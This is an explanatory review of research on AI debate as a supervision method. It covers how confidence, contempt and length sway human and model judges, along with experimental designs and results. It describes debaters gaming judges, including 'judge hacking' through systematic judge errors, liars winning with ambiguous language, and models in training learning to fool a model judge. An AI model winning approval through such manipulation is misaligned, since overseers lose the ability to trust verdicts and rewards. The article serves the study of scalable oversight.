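# How Tone, Civility and Rhetorical Dominance Sway Judges in AI Debate

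## How an AI debate is judged, and how an effect of style is measured

AI debate is a way to supervise AI systems on questions the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable or less capable judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The judge may be a person or a language model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way of training AI. The developer rewards the system that wins, so over many debates the system learns to argue in whatever way wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make being right the surest way to win.

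The claim depends on judges as much as on debaters. Someone who reads two arguments may respond to the evidence, but also to how sure each side sounds, how scornfully it treats the other, or how much it writes. If manner wins verdicts, debaters will learn it in training. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. An experiment that tests whether manner sways judges has to separate the manner of an argument from its truth, which is difficult.

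### One debate, from question to reward

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) uses the question "Can sharks get cancer?", drawn from a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The right answer is yes. To set up a debate, an experimenter assigns "yes" to debater A and "no" to debater B, and tells each to convince the judge. The debaters are often two copies of the same model. In the original proposal for AI debate, the systems chose their own answers and could agree. Most experimenters now assign the answers so that one debater always defends the false one.

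The debate then runs for a fixed number of rounds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used three, with at most 100 words per debater in each. The debaters wrote simultaneously, seeing only the earlier rounds. In the alternating form, B reads A's speech before answering it. Carro and colleagues avoided that form because earlier work had found that judges leaned towards the second speaker, although *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two forms and found no significant difference. Order could still affect judges when debaters write simultaneously, because one speech appears above the other on the page, so Carro and colleagues produced each debate in both orders.

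In the shark debate, A might open with reports of malignant tumours in sharks, while B points to the shark's unusual immune system. In the second round, B replies that such tumours are rare, and A answers that they still occur. After the third round, the judge picks an answer and often gives a confidence rating.

The judge's verdict determines each debater's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by self-play, with one copy solving a mathematics problem and another attacking the solution. A model judge voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was its share of the votes, so a player with six votes received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and asked the judge for the probability that each answer was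 correct. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave their answer. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the debaters scored −0.32 and −2.32 respectively.

Both formulas deliberately omit a term for the truth, because debate is meant for questions where nobody has an answer key to train on. But this also means that a debater gets the same reward whether it wins through contempt or evidence.

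### Why the judge is weaker, and what the comparisons are for

Debate is meant for a future in which AI systems know more and reason better than their supervisors, so experimenters have to imitate that gap with the judges they have. Irving and colleagues suggested substituting a gap in knowledge for the gap in reasoning, by giving the debaters a source that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues did this with long science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a smaller model as judge and never updated it, reasoning that a laboratory might well use its previous model to supervise the training of its next one. Manner probably sways weak judges most, because they have little else to go by when they cannot check an argument.

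Experimenters compare debate with simpler arrangements, most often consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which is right half of the time, and nobody opposes it. They intended it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs, where the rater also hears only one side. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time, so the gap in judges' accuracy between consultancy and debate measures what an opponent adds. Khan and colleagues gave a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so that the judge had the same amount to read in both.

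Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge, because the experimenter so often makes the consultant argue for a wrong answer. For that reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it believes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer side by side. Double consultancy differs from debate only in that neither side replies to the other, so comparing the two measures the effect of refutation. The comparison also matters for civility, because a lone consultant can sound certain but has no opponent to insult.

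In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help, which shows what the judge knew beforehand. If most judges already know that sharks get cancer, a high score after the debate can't be credited to the debate. Carro and colleagues build this check into the session by asking each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate.

All these comparisons vary who speaks to the judge. To measure style, an experimenter has to keep the speakers and vary how they speak.

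### What counts as style

Style here means anything about how an argument is presented that can change without changing its evidence or reasoning. Different elements of style may sway judges in different directions. Stated confidence is how sure the speaker claims to be. Emphasis means stressing a point through repetition, intensifiers or a striking last line. Hostility means attacking the opponent with insults or accusations of bad faith, and dismissiveness means treating the opponent's point as unworthy of an answer. Both are uncivil. Length counts as style when the extra words add no facts or reasons. Jargon counts as style when it makes a point sound more expert but plain words would make the point equally well. Rhetorical dominance means controlling the exchange through certainty, attacks, emphasis or length, regardless of the merits of the argument.

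The table puts debater A's argument about sharks, invented for illustration, in three ways.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Biologists have found malignant tumours in sharks. A malignant tumour is a cancer. So sharks can get cancer. |
| Confident | Biologists have found malignant tumours in sharks. A malignant tumour is a cancer. There is no doubt whatever: sharks can get cancer. |
| Contemptuous | Biologists have found malignant tumours in sharks. A malignant tumour is a cancer, as five minutes' reading would have taught my opponent. Sharks can get cancer, and only a fool or a liar would tell you otherwise. |

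Every version presents the same evidence and draws the same inference. But the contemptuous version also sounds confident, because calling an opponent a fool implies certainty. If an experiment compared it only with the neutral version, researchers could not tell whether the judge had responded to the insult or to the certainty. To measure the effect of hostility, they need to compare the contemptuous version with the confident one.

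Confidence is hard to classify as style because it can carry real information. If a speaker is calibrated, meaning that claims they make with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, a judge should take their stated confidence into account. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters could be required to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Under that proposal, confidence is part of the content. It becomes mere style when it no longer reflects the speaker's reasons for belief, as when an experimenter adds it regardless of who is right. A judge who still relies on it makes an error within the experiment, though the same habit may serve that judge well among honest, calibrated speakers.

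Changing only the style of a speech takes care. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote two plans for the debates in their detective-story experiment. A content plan fixed which facts and inferences each speech contained, and a style plan fixed how the speaker expressed them, without changing the evidence or the degree of certainty. They then rewrote only one side's speeches and kept the other's word for word, so that a changed verdict could not come from a better or worse reply. This also means that the opponent never gets to object to the style. One of their four manipulations still goes beyond style as defined here, because the "verbose" version adds a second supporting reason with its own facts, which a judge may reasonably count in its favour.

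Using a language model to rewrite answers also risks changing more than their tone. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested model judges on answers that another model had rewritten in cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tones. They caution that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so the judges may have been reacting partly to the loss of clarity.

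### Why accuracy hides an effect of style

Style can change many verdicts while barely changing accuracy, the natural measure, which is how often the judge picks the right answer. Suppose that the right side wins 70% of the time when both debaters are neutral, and that judges somewhat favour forceful speakers.

| Who is forceful | How often the right side wins |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 70% |
| The right side | 77% |
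| The wrong side | 62% |

If the forceful side is right in half of the debates, accuracy averages 69.5%, half a point below the neutral figure. But a side's chance of winning changes by about 15 points depending on which debater is forceful, an effect that someone looking only at accuracy would miss. Training on these verdicts rewards force in every debate, including those where the forceful side is right.

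A similar effect has been found with single answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation attached. The explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the type of explanation. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also rejected fewer right answers. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a statistical method, to measure separately how well the judges told right answers from wrong ones and how readily they accepted answers. On average, only the readiness to accept clearly changed. These were not debates, and an explanation is more than style, but the same arithmetic applies to a debate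 judge, which can lean towards one kind of argument with little change in overall accuracy.

Elasky and colleagues point out that accuracy also misleads because a judge who defaults to one verdict scores well whenever that verdict is more often correct.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which the experimenter gives the style to the right side in some debates, to the wrong side in an equal number, and to neither side in others for comparison. Speaking order also needs to be balanced. Liu and colleagues let the side with the true answer speak first in two of their four stories and second in the other two.

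### The style shift

From a crossed experiment one can estimate how far style moves the verdict. The model that Liu and colleagues fitted is

logit P(side A wins) = a + bX

where X is +1 if A has the style, −1 if B has it, and 0 if neither does. The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). The constant a is the judges' lean towards side A when neither side has the style, for instance because A spoke first. The coefficient b is the pull of the style. If b is positive, judges reward it; if b is negative, they punish it.

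Log-odds mean little to most readers, so the last step turns the result back into a probability with the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Side A wins with probability s(a + b) when it has the style and s(a − b) when its opponent does. Moving the style from B to A takes two steps, first away from B and then over to A. Half of the difference is therefore the effect of one step:

style shift = ½ [s(a + b) − s(a − b)]

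If a = 0, so that neutral debates are evenly split, and b = 0.35, then s(0.35) is 0.587 and s(−0.35) is 0.413. The difference is 0.173, and half of that is 0.087, so the style shift is about 8.7 percentage points. A side that would have won 50 debates in 100 wins nearly 59 by adopting the style.

How many points a given b shifts the result depends on a. With a = 2, where A wins 88% of neutral debates, b = 0.35 yields a shift of only 3.7 points. Style has the largest effect when the judge is undecided, as a weak judge facing a hard question often is. The margin of error depends on the number of verdicts. With 400 verdicts, half with the style on each side, an estimate of 8.7 points has a margin of just under five points either way. With 100 verdicts, the margin is almost ten, so the estimate could not be distinguished from zero.

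The formula also doesn't cover debates in which both sides are forceful. Two equal effects might cancel out, or the forcefulness might make the evidence harder to follow and lower accuracy. Only testing such debates can show which happens. They matter because training that rewards forcefulness would push both debaters towards it.

### When only the false side is forceful

Agarwal and Khanna always gave one agent the true answer and told it to explain that answer neutrally. They always gave the other agent a false answer and told it to argue forcefully and emotionally, without showing any doubt. This means they did not vary style and truth independently. A third model then picked the answer it thought was correct. The main measure was the share of this judge's verdicts that went to the false answer, with each verdict weighted by the judge's confidence in it. In their paper's title, Agarwal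 and Khanna describe such errors as persuasion overriding truth.

The design cannot support that reading. Suppose the model also includes a term cT, where T is +1 if side A is right and −1 if side B is, and c measures the advantage of having the correct answer. Because the forceful side is always the wrong side, X equals −T, and the two terms merge into (c − b)T, so the data can only be used to estimate the difference between c and b. If the right side wins 62% of the time, c − b is about 0.5. Judges may be good at recognising the correct answer but swayed by force (c = 0.85, b = 0.35), indifferent to force and poor at the questions (c = 0.5, b = 0), or even put off by force and worse still at the questions (c = 0.15, b = −0.35). Agarwal and Khanna randomised which answer came first and varied the length from 30 to 300 words, which are sensible precautions, but neither separates the effect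 of force from the effect of being wrong. The forceful agent was also free to write its own argument, so the content differed along with the tone.

Adding debates between two neutral sides would show whether force makes a falsehood more successful, but not how force affects a true answer's chances. Studies that apply a style only to wrong answers have the same gap. For example, a rewriting prompt from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) restates an incorrect answer with expert certainty without changing its claim. This fairly tests whether a judge accepts confident falsehoods, but it can't show whether confidence would help a true answer as much.

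Lukassen and colleagues show that testing a feature on only the better or only the worse answer can be badly misleading. They attached invented citations to one of two answers and gave the pairs to judges built to return probabilities instead of text. The typical judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one, because the judges marked down whichever answer carried the citation. An experimenter who had added citations only to the worse answers would have reported that they improved accuracy.

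## Three views on whether style decides debates

Researchers who agree that judges favour forceful speakers can still disagree about whether debate is a sound way to train AI. Some may expect an opponent to undo most of the damage, while others expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge. A third group thinks either can happen, depending on the judge and the rules.

### An opponent keeps style in check

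Irving and colleagues argue for debate on the grounds that an opponent can easily expose a weak claim. In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob needs a fact to answer her, such as that an expedited passport service takes two weeks, because praising Bali with more conviction would not address her objection.

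Lying is harder still, because a lie has to be consistent with everything the opponent can point to. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph and argue to a judge, who cannot see it, about whether it shows a cat or a dog. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice can reply that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would be green too. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice may show the judge. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in informal play.

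Their mathematical argument works in the same way. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the halves is false, and Bob picks a false one. They keep halving the range until one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could settle any question in PSPACE this way, while the judge does only quick calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

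But the judge in this proof is an algorithm, which checks the last step correctly regardless of the debaters' tone. Their one experiment with machines also left out language. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. With six pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the classifier recognised 59.4% of digits from random pixels. Neither result can show that a person would resist a confident or contemptuous speaker.

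For natural-language debates, Irving and colleagues relied on the design of the game. Debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for any argument they leave unanswered. Trying to overwhelm an opponent with many arguments therefore gives that opponent more to attack. And because both debaters are copies of one model, neither should be clever enough to tell lies that the other can't refute. The same reasoning extends to rhetoric. If scorn wins votes, both copies can use it, and neither gains an advantage. Irving and colleagues hoped that being convincing would come to mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship".

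They also saw how this could fail. A judge who learns that one of Bob's points was misleading may still believe another that is more emotionally convincing. A losing debater also has reason to gamble on misleading the judge, much as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. They acknowledged that training an AI to be convincing sounds dangerous, but thought the obvious alternative, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, was worse because the two could settle on the same consistent lie.

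The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) still counts debate among the most promising ways to supervise highly capable AI, and Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters can make judges more accurate. But exposing a bluff can be harder than the holiday example suggests. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address arguments so tangled that an honest opponent may know there is a flaw but be unable to find it. They propose rules under which, given certain assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as the dishonest side.

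Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, in what order and how to frame them. In their mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, a debater could slant its reports slightly without hurting its chance of winning, because the judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies. An opponent may therefore stop false answers from winning but have little control over how the winner speaks.

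### Judges can reward manner over truth

Liu and colleagues observe that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Suppose Bob answers Alice's objection about the passport by mocking her timid taste in holidays. If the judge laughs and forgets the passport, Bob wins and training reinforces the mockery.

Irving raised this danger himself less than a year after the original proposal. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe debate as an amplifier. Biased judges who are willing to change their minds can reach better answers than they would have found alone, but judges who welcome anything that confirms their bias become more biased, because feeding that bias is the best way to win them over. This can happen even if the debater doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since an AI that learns only from people's verdicts might have no notion of truth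 apart from what people say is best.

Irving and Askell concluded that only experiments could show how well people judge debates, and called on social scientists to run them. AI could not yet debate well in natural language, so they proposed that people play all the roles. They wanted the experiments to test whether honesty is the winning strategy even for practised debaters, who might get away with lies that average debaters could not. They also recommended removing "tells" that would not give away an AI, such as a liar's tone of voice or slow answers. Showing judges a finished transcript removes many of these.

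One of their seven research questions was whether people judge better when debaters make calm, factual statements or when they stir up strong emotions. They did not assume that calm was better. The original proposal cited a study by Goel and Vartanian (2011) in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a lay judge believed the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't notice, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. OpenAI continued such work in late 2019, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. According to AISI, OpenAI's studies with people showed that malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language.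 Judges can evidently go wrong even when debaters are neither forceful nor rude.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata developed the worry into a theory in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In a recursive debate, the debaters break a hard question into smaller ones, as Alice and Bob did with the primes, until the judge can settle one directly. As Carro and colleagues report, the three show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. This requires that the judge's errors follow a pattern and that a debater can steer towards a claim the judge gets wrong.

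Asking more judges averages out random errors, so they do less harm than systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a function that draws its answers at random from a distribution. Enough samples will remove the noise, but not a consistent mistake. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if the same trick works on all of them, so that each has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

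A debater who steers the debate can make even a judge's rare errors matter. A judge who is wrong about only 2% of the small questions that could come up would seldom go wrong if they came up at random. But a dishonest debater helps choose which question the debate ends on, and may need to find only one that the judge gets wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial how well the judge does on the worst claim a debater can reach, not just on the average claim. Carro and colleagues concede that their experiment covers only the average, because their debaters defended assigned statements. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

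If judges trust certainty too much, debaters can exploit that bias more easily than a gap in the judges' knowledge. They can sound certain about anything, but to exploit a gap they have to steer the debate towards a particular topic. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries may help, though not if the jurors share the same bias. Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical model judges held the same false belief, majority voting preserved the error and adding judges did not help.

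The theory shows that dishonest debaters could win, but not how often they would. An honest opponent can also steer the debate, and only experiments can measure judges' errors. Kenton and colleagues found that models in training learned to fool a model judge, though less so when they faced an opponent. There is still little evidence on human judges. Seven years after Irving and Askell's appeal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call the cognitive and social properties of the human judgements used in alignment "strikingly under-examined".

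### The outcome depends on the judge and the rules

If debate amplifies both good and bad judgement, it should help judges above some level of ability and harm those below it. Irving and Askell proposed such a threshold, and Google DeepMind took up the idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Carro and colleagues' results suggest that debate's effect depends on the judge, but not that more able judges always gain more. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

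How a judge uses an argument may matter as much as the judge's general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about debates on code and logic, recommends checking whether the judge treats a criticism as something to verify or as testimony. A judge who relies on testimony has to decide whom to trust, and may well take confidence or contempt as a clue.

Rules can change the result even when the judge and the debaters stay the same. In the digit experiment, the honest program won 88.9% of the six-pixel games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar did not have to.

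This position is hard to act on. Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition, and say it could differ so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. Without an answer key, developers cannot check directly whether a judge meets the threshold, so they have to test the judge on questions with known answers and hope the result carries over.

### What the disagreement comes down to

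To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose that being right adds 0.8 to the honest side's log-odds of winning. If nothing else favours either side, the honest side wins 69% of debates. If the liar has an advantage in style, that advantage subtracts from the 0.8.

| Liar's style edge | Honest side's log-odds | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 61% |
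| 0.8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 45% |

Researchers can disagree about how large an edge style gives a debater, whether both sides can use that edge equally, whether training increases it faster than the advantage of arguing for the truth, and whether rules can reduce it.

An edge of 0.35 reduces accuracy but leaves honesty as the better strategy, while an edge above 0.8 would favor lying. The smaller figure is realistic because it is close to the average effect that Liu and colleagues measured in human judges, if the debates are otherwise even. But nobody had trained their debaters against those judges, and a debater with thousands of rounds of practice might find a larger edge.

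If forceful language helps the honest side as much as the liar, the honest side wins 69% of debates again. Self-play guarantees equal skill, but the same style may still help one side more. An honest debater who is unsure cannot match a liar's certainty without misrepresenting the evidence. If forceful language gives the liar an advantage of 0.7 and the honest side only 0.3, the honest side wins 60%. The imbalance could also favour the honest side, for instance if judges punish exposed mistakes more severely when the speaker sounded confident. Even when the advantages cancel, forceful language on both sides can obscure evidence. If that cuts the truth advantage to 0.5, the honest side wins only 62%.

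Training may improve both the evidence that debaters find and the way they present it. Suppose it raises the truth advantage from 0.8 to 1.2. If the liar's edge also grows, from 0.35 to 0.5, the honest side's win rate rises from 61% to 67%. If the edge grows to 1.0 instead, the win rate falls to 55%, even though honest debaters have become better at showing that they are right.

A developer could try to shrink the edge by banning insults, or by telling the judge to "ignore persuasive language", as Kenton and colleagues told their model judge. Halving an edge of 1.0 would raise the honest side's win rate from 45% to 57% if the truth advantage stayed at 0.8. But rules can also hinder honest argument. If a word limit halved the edge but left so little room for evidence that the truth advantage fell to 0.3, the honest side would still win only 45% of debates.

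## Whether debate leads judges to the truth when debaters get more persuasive

Judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive if opponents can counter the influence of each other's style, because skill helps most on the side that has the evidence. But if judges reward manner over truth, more persuasive debaters should mislead them more often. Researchers have run experiments relevant to these predictions since 2022, at first with people in every role.

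### Early experiments with human debaters

In an early experiment, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate when they saw both arguments. Neither argument answered the other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

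Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates, in which skilled human debaters could quote from the story hidden from the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. The debaters' skill seemed to matter, so the next step was to vary it deliberately.

### Selecting the most persuasive argument

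Khan and colleagues tested this with language models. The judge had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one to questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds got wrong, so the answers were clear to anyone who knew the story but hard to guess.

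Debaters could again quote from the hidden story. A program compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story in which that answer was correct.

To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues used best-of-16 sampling, in which the debater wrote up to 16 versions of each speech. A second model stood in for the judge and, like the judge, had not read the story. It read each version alongside a stock reply in which the opponent only insisted on being right, then estimated how likely the speaker's answer was to be correct. The debater used the version with the highest estimate. This method is similar to training the debater a little to win the judge's approval, and it does not use the correct answer.

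With these debaters, both people and models judged far better after a debate than without help.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The human figures come from 21 judges and 47 questions. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy. The model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap.

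Khan and colleagues tested the prediction in a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. They gave each debater an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. They also gave each debater separate ratings for arguing the right answer and arguing the wrong one. The gap between these two ratings measures the truth advantage, and it tended to be larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Copies of the same debater then argued against each other on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger.

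In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to argue well for correct answers during their ordinary training, and had more room to improve at defending false ones. In a debate, selection also helps the opponent, who can use it to find the passage that a liar leaves out. Judges often suspected that a consultant was hiding evidence but could not get it by asking. This was a cause of 74% of human judges' errors in consultancy.

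These trends come mostly from model judges. To check them with people, Khan and colleagues ran an experiment with two weaker debaters. Human judges were less accurate than in any experiment with GPT-4 debaters, which fits the trend, although each experiment used different questions. The two weaker debaters did about equally well with people, even though model judges had rated one 139 points higher, enough to win 69% of debates against the other. People and models evidently find different things persuasive, so a debater that learns to persuade one may not persuade the other.

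There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, models trained to be honest often conceded when they had to defend a falsehood. Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers and adjusted the instructions to reduce this, but any remaining reluctance to lie would make the truth look easier to defend than it is. Second, choosing among 16 drafts is weak pressure compared with training. It can only select tricks the model already produces, whereas reinforcement learning can develop new ones over thousands of debates.

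### Why persuasiveness is more than tone

Selecting speeches for persuasiveness can change their evidence, reasoning and manner together. In one example from Khan and colleagues, a debater has to show that a story's narrator does not regard Gorb, a man who claims to be from another planet and asks him for a job, as a hero. One draft quotes the narrator's suspicion of a swindle and his curt goodbye, and says these show "a definitive lack of faith". Another quotes the narrator saying that he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which weakens the debater's case. The rating model gave the first draft a probability above 99.9% and the second about 95%. The first draft has better evidence and also sounds more certain, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these raised its score.

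Other results suggest that much of the debaters' persuasiveness came from evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. Of the human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues also read every debate that a human judge had got wrong. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, and in 25% the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. They did not list being won over by confidence or scorn as a cause of the judges' errors. But they worked from the transcripts and the judges' own explanations, and people may not notice when a speaker's manner sways them.

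Khan and colleagues came closer to separating evidence from presentation in a further test, which let debaters use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The model judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made the judge less accurate, which helped the side with the wrong answer. Because the arguments included inferences and explanations as well as framing and tone, the test does not show that tone caused the harm.

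Before Khan and colleagues limited the length of speeches, model judges favoured longer arguments even when they were worse. Debaters told to write 300 words earned higher ratings than the same models told to write 100. The researchers could not tell whether some of their early improvements had made the debaters better or merely wordier, so they threw out every speech of fewer than 70 or more than 150 words. They also found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. The good results of debate thus come from a setting in which the researchers had already stopped debaters from winning by length and warned judges about unverified quotations.

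Khan and colleagues asked whether optimising for approval as a whole favours the truth, so it made sense to let everything vary together. Liu and colleagues held the content fixed because they were studying style.

Comparing debate with consultancy may also make rebuttal look more useful than it is. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges got 65.7% of hard questions right after a debate and 62.0% after double consultancy, in which they heard a case for each answer but no replies. On easy questions the figures were 82.5% and 82.2%. Much of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore seems to come from hearing a case for each answer. If so, the opponent's chance to expose a bluff, which the optimistic view relies on, accounts for only a small part of that lead.

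### Debates without a hidden source

When only the debaters can read a story, they have information the judge needs. In many of the cases debate is meant for, however, the judge and debaters will have the same information, and the debaters will reason better. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered both situations, using nine sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Language models played every role. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the debating, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

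Debate beat consultancy throughout. When only the debaters could see a source text, debate also beat direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. Without a hidden text, its advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from reading debates, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better without them. Similarly, in earlier trials by Khan and colleagues, a GPT-4 judge reading debates between GPT-4 debaters did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten benchmarks.

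Kenton and colleagues also repeated the persuasiveness test with five debaters of different strength. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. On questions about a text hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, and their advantage when arguing for the right answer was slightly larger. The other questions showed no clear trend. Choosing the best of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The earlier test used a different selection method and sixteen drafts, but this result is still a reason not to assume that more persuasive debaters are more helpful to the judge.

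Another of their comparisons is closer to how a laboratory might use debate. They looked at cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have given anyway, rather than one assigned to it. That answer was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. When a consultant argued alone for its own wrong answer, the judge usually accepted it. When an opponent replied, the judge caught many more of these mistakes but also rejected more of the right answers. An opponent therefore makes judges harder to convince whether the AI is right or wrong.

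### Judges who already have an opinion

On contested subjects, unlike the plot of an old science-fiction story, a judge may favour one side before the debate begins. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans as judges who either accepted the scientific consensus on Covid-19 or doubted it. The sceptics believed, for example, that people had made the virus and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judge assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

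Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both sceptical judges and the others. Consultancy helped the sceptics somewhat but lowered the others' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. The non-sceptics abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

In the consultancy sessions, a single speaker could also persuade judges of either the right or the wrong answer, but succeeded more often when arguing for the right one. Judges who were wrong changed sides 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer, while judges who were right changed sides 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

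The comparison between debate and consultancy is limited because the debate judges were a selected and more practised group. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges might have done better with a consultant too. Judges began both sets of sessions with similar accuracy, so the debate judges did not simply know more, but they may have been better at using what they read. The rise in accuracy within the debate sessions does not depend on this comparison.

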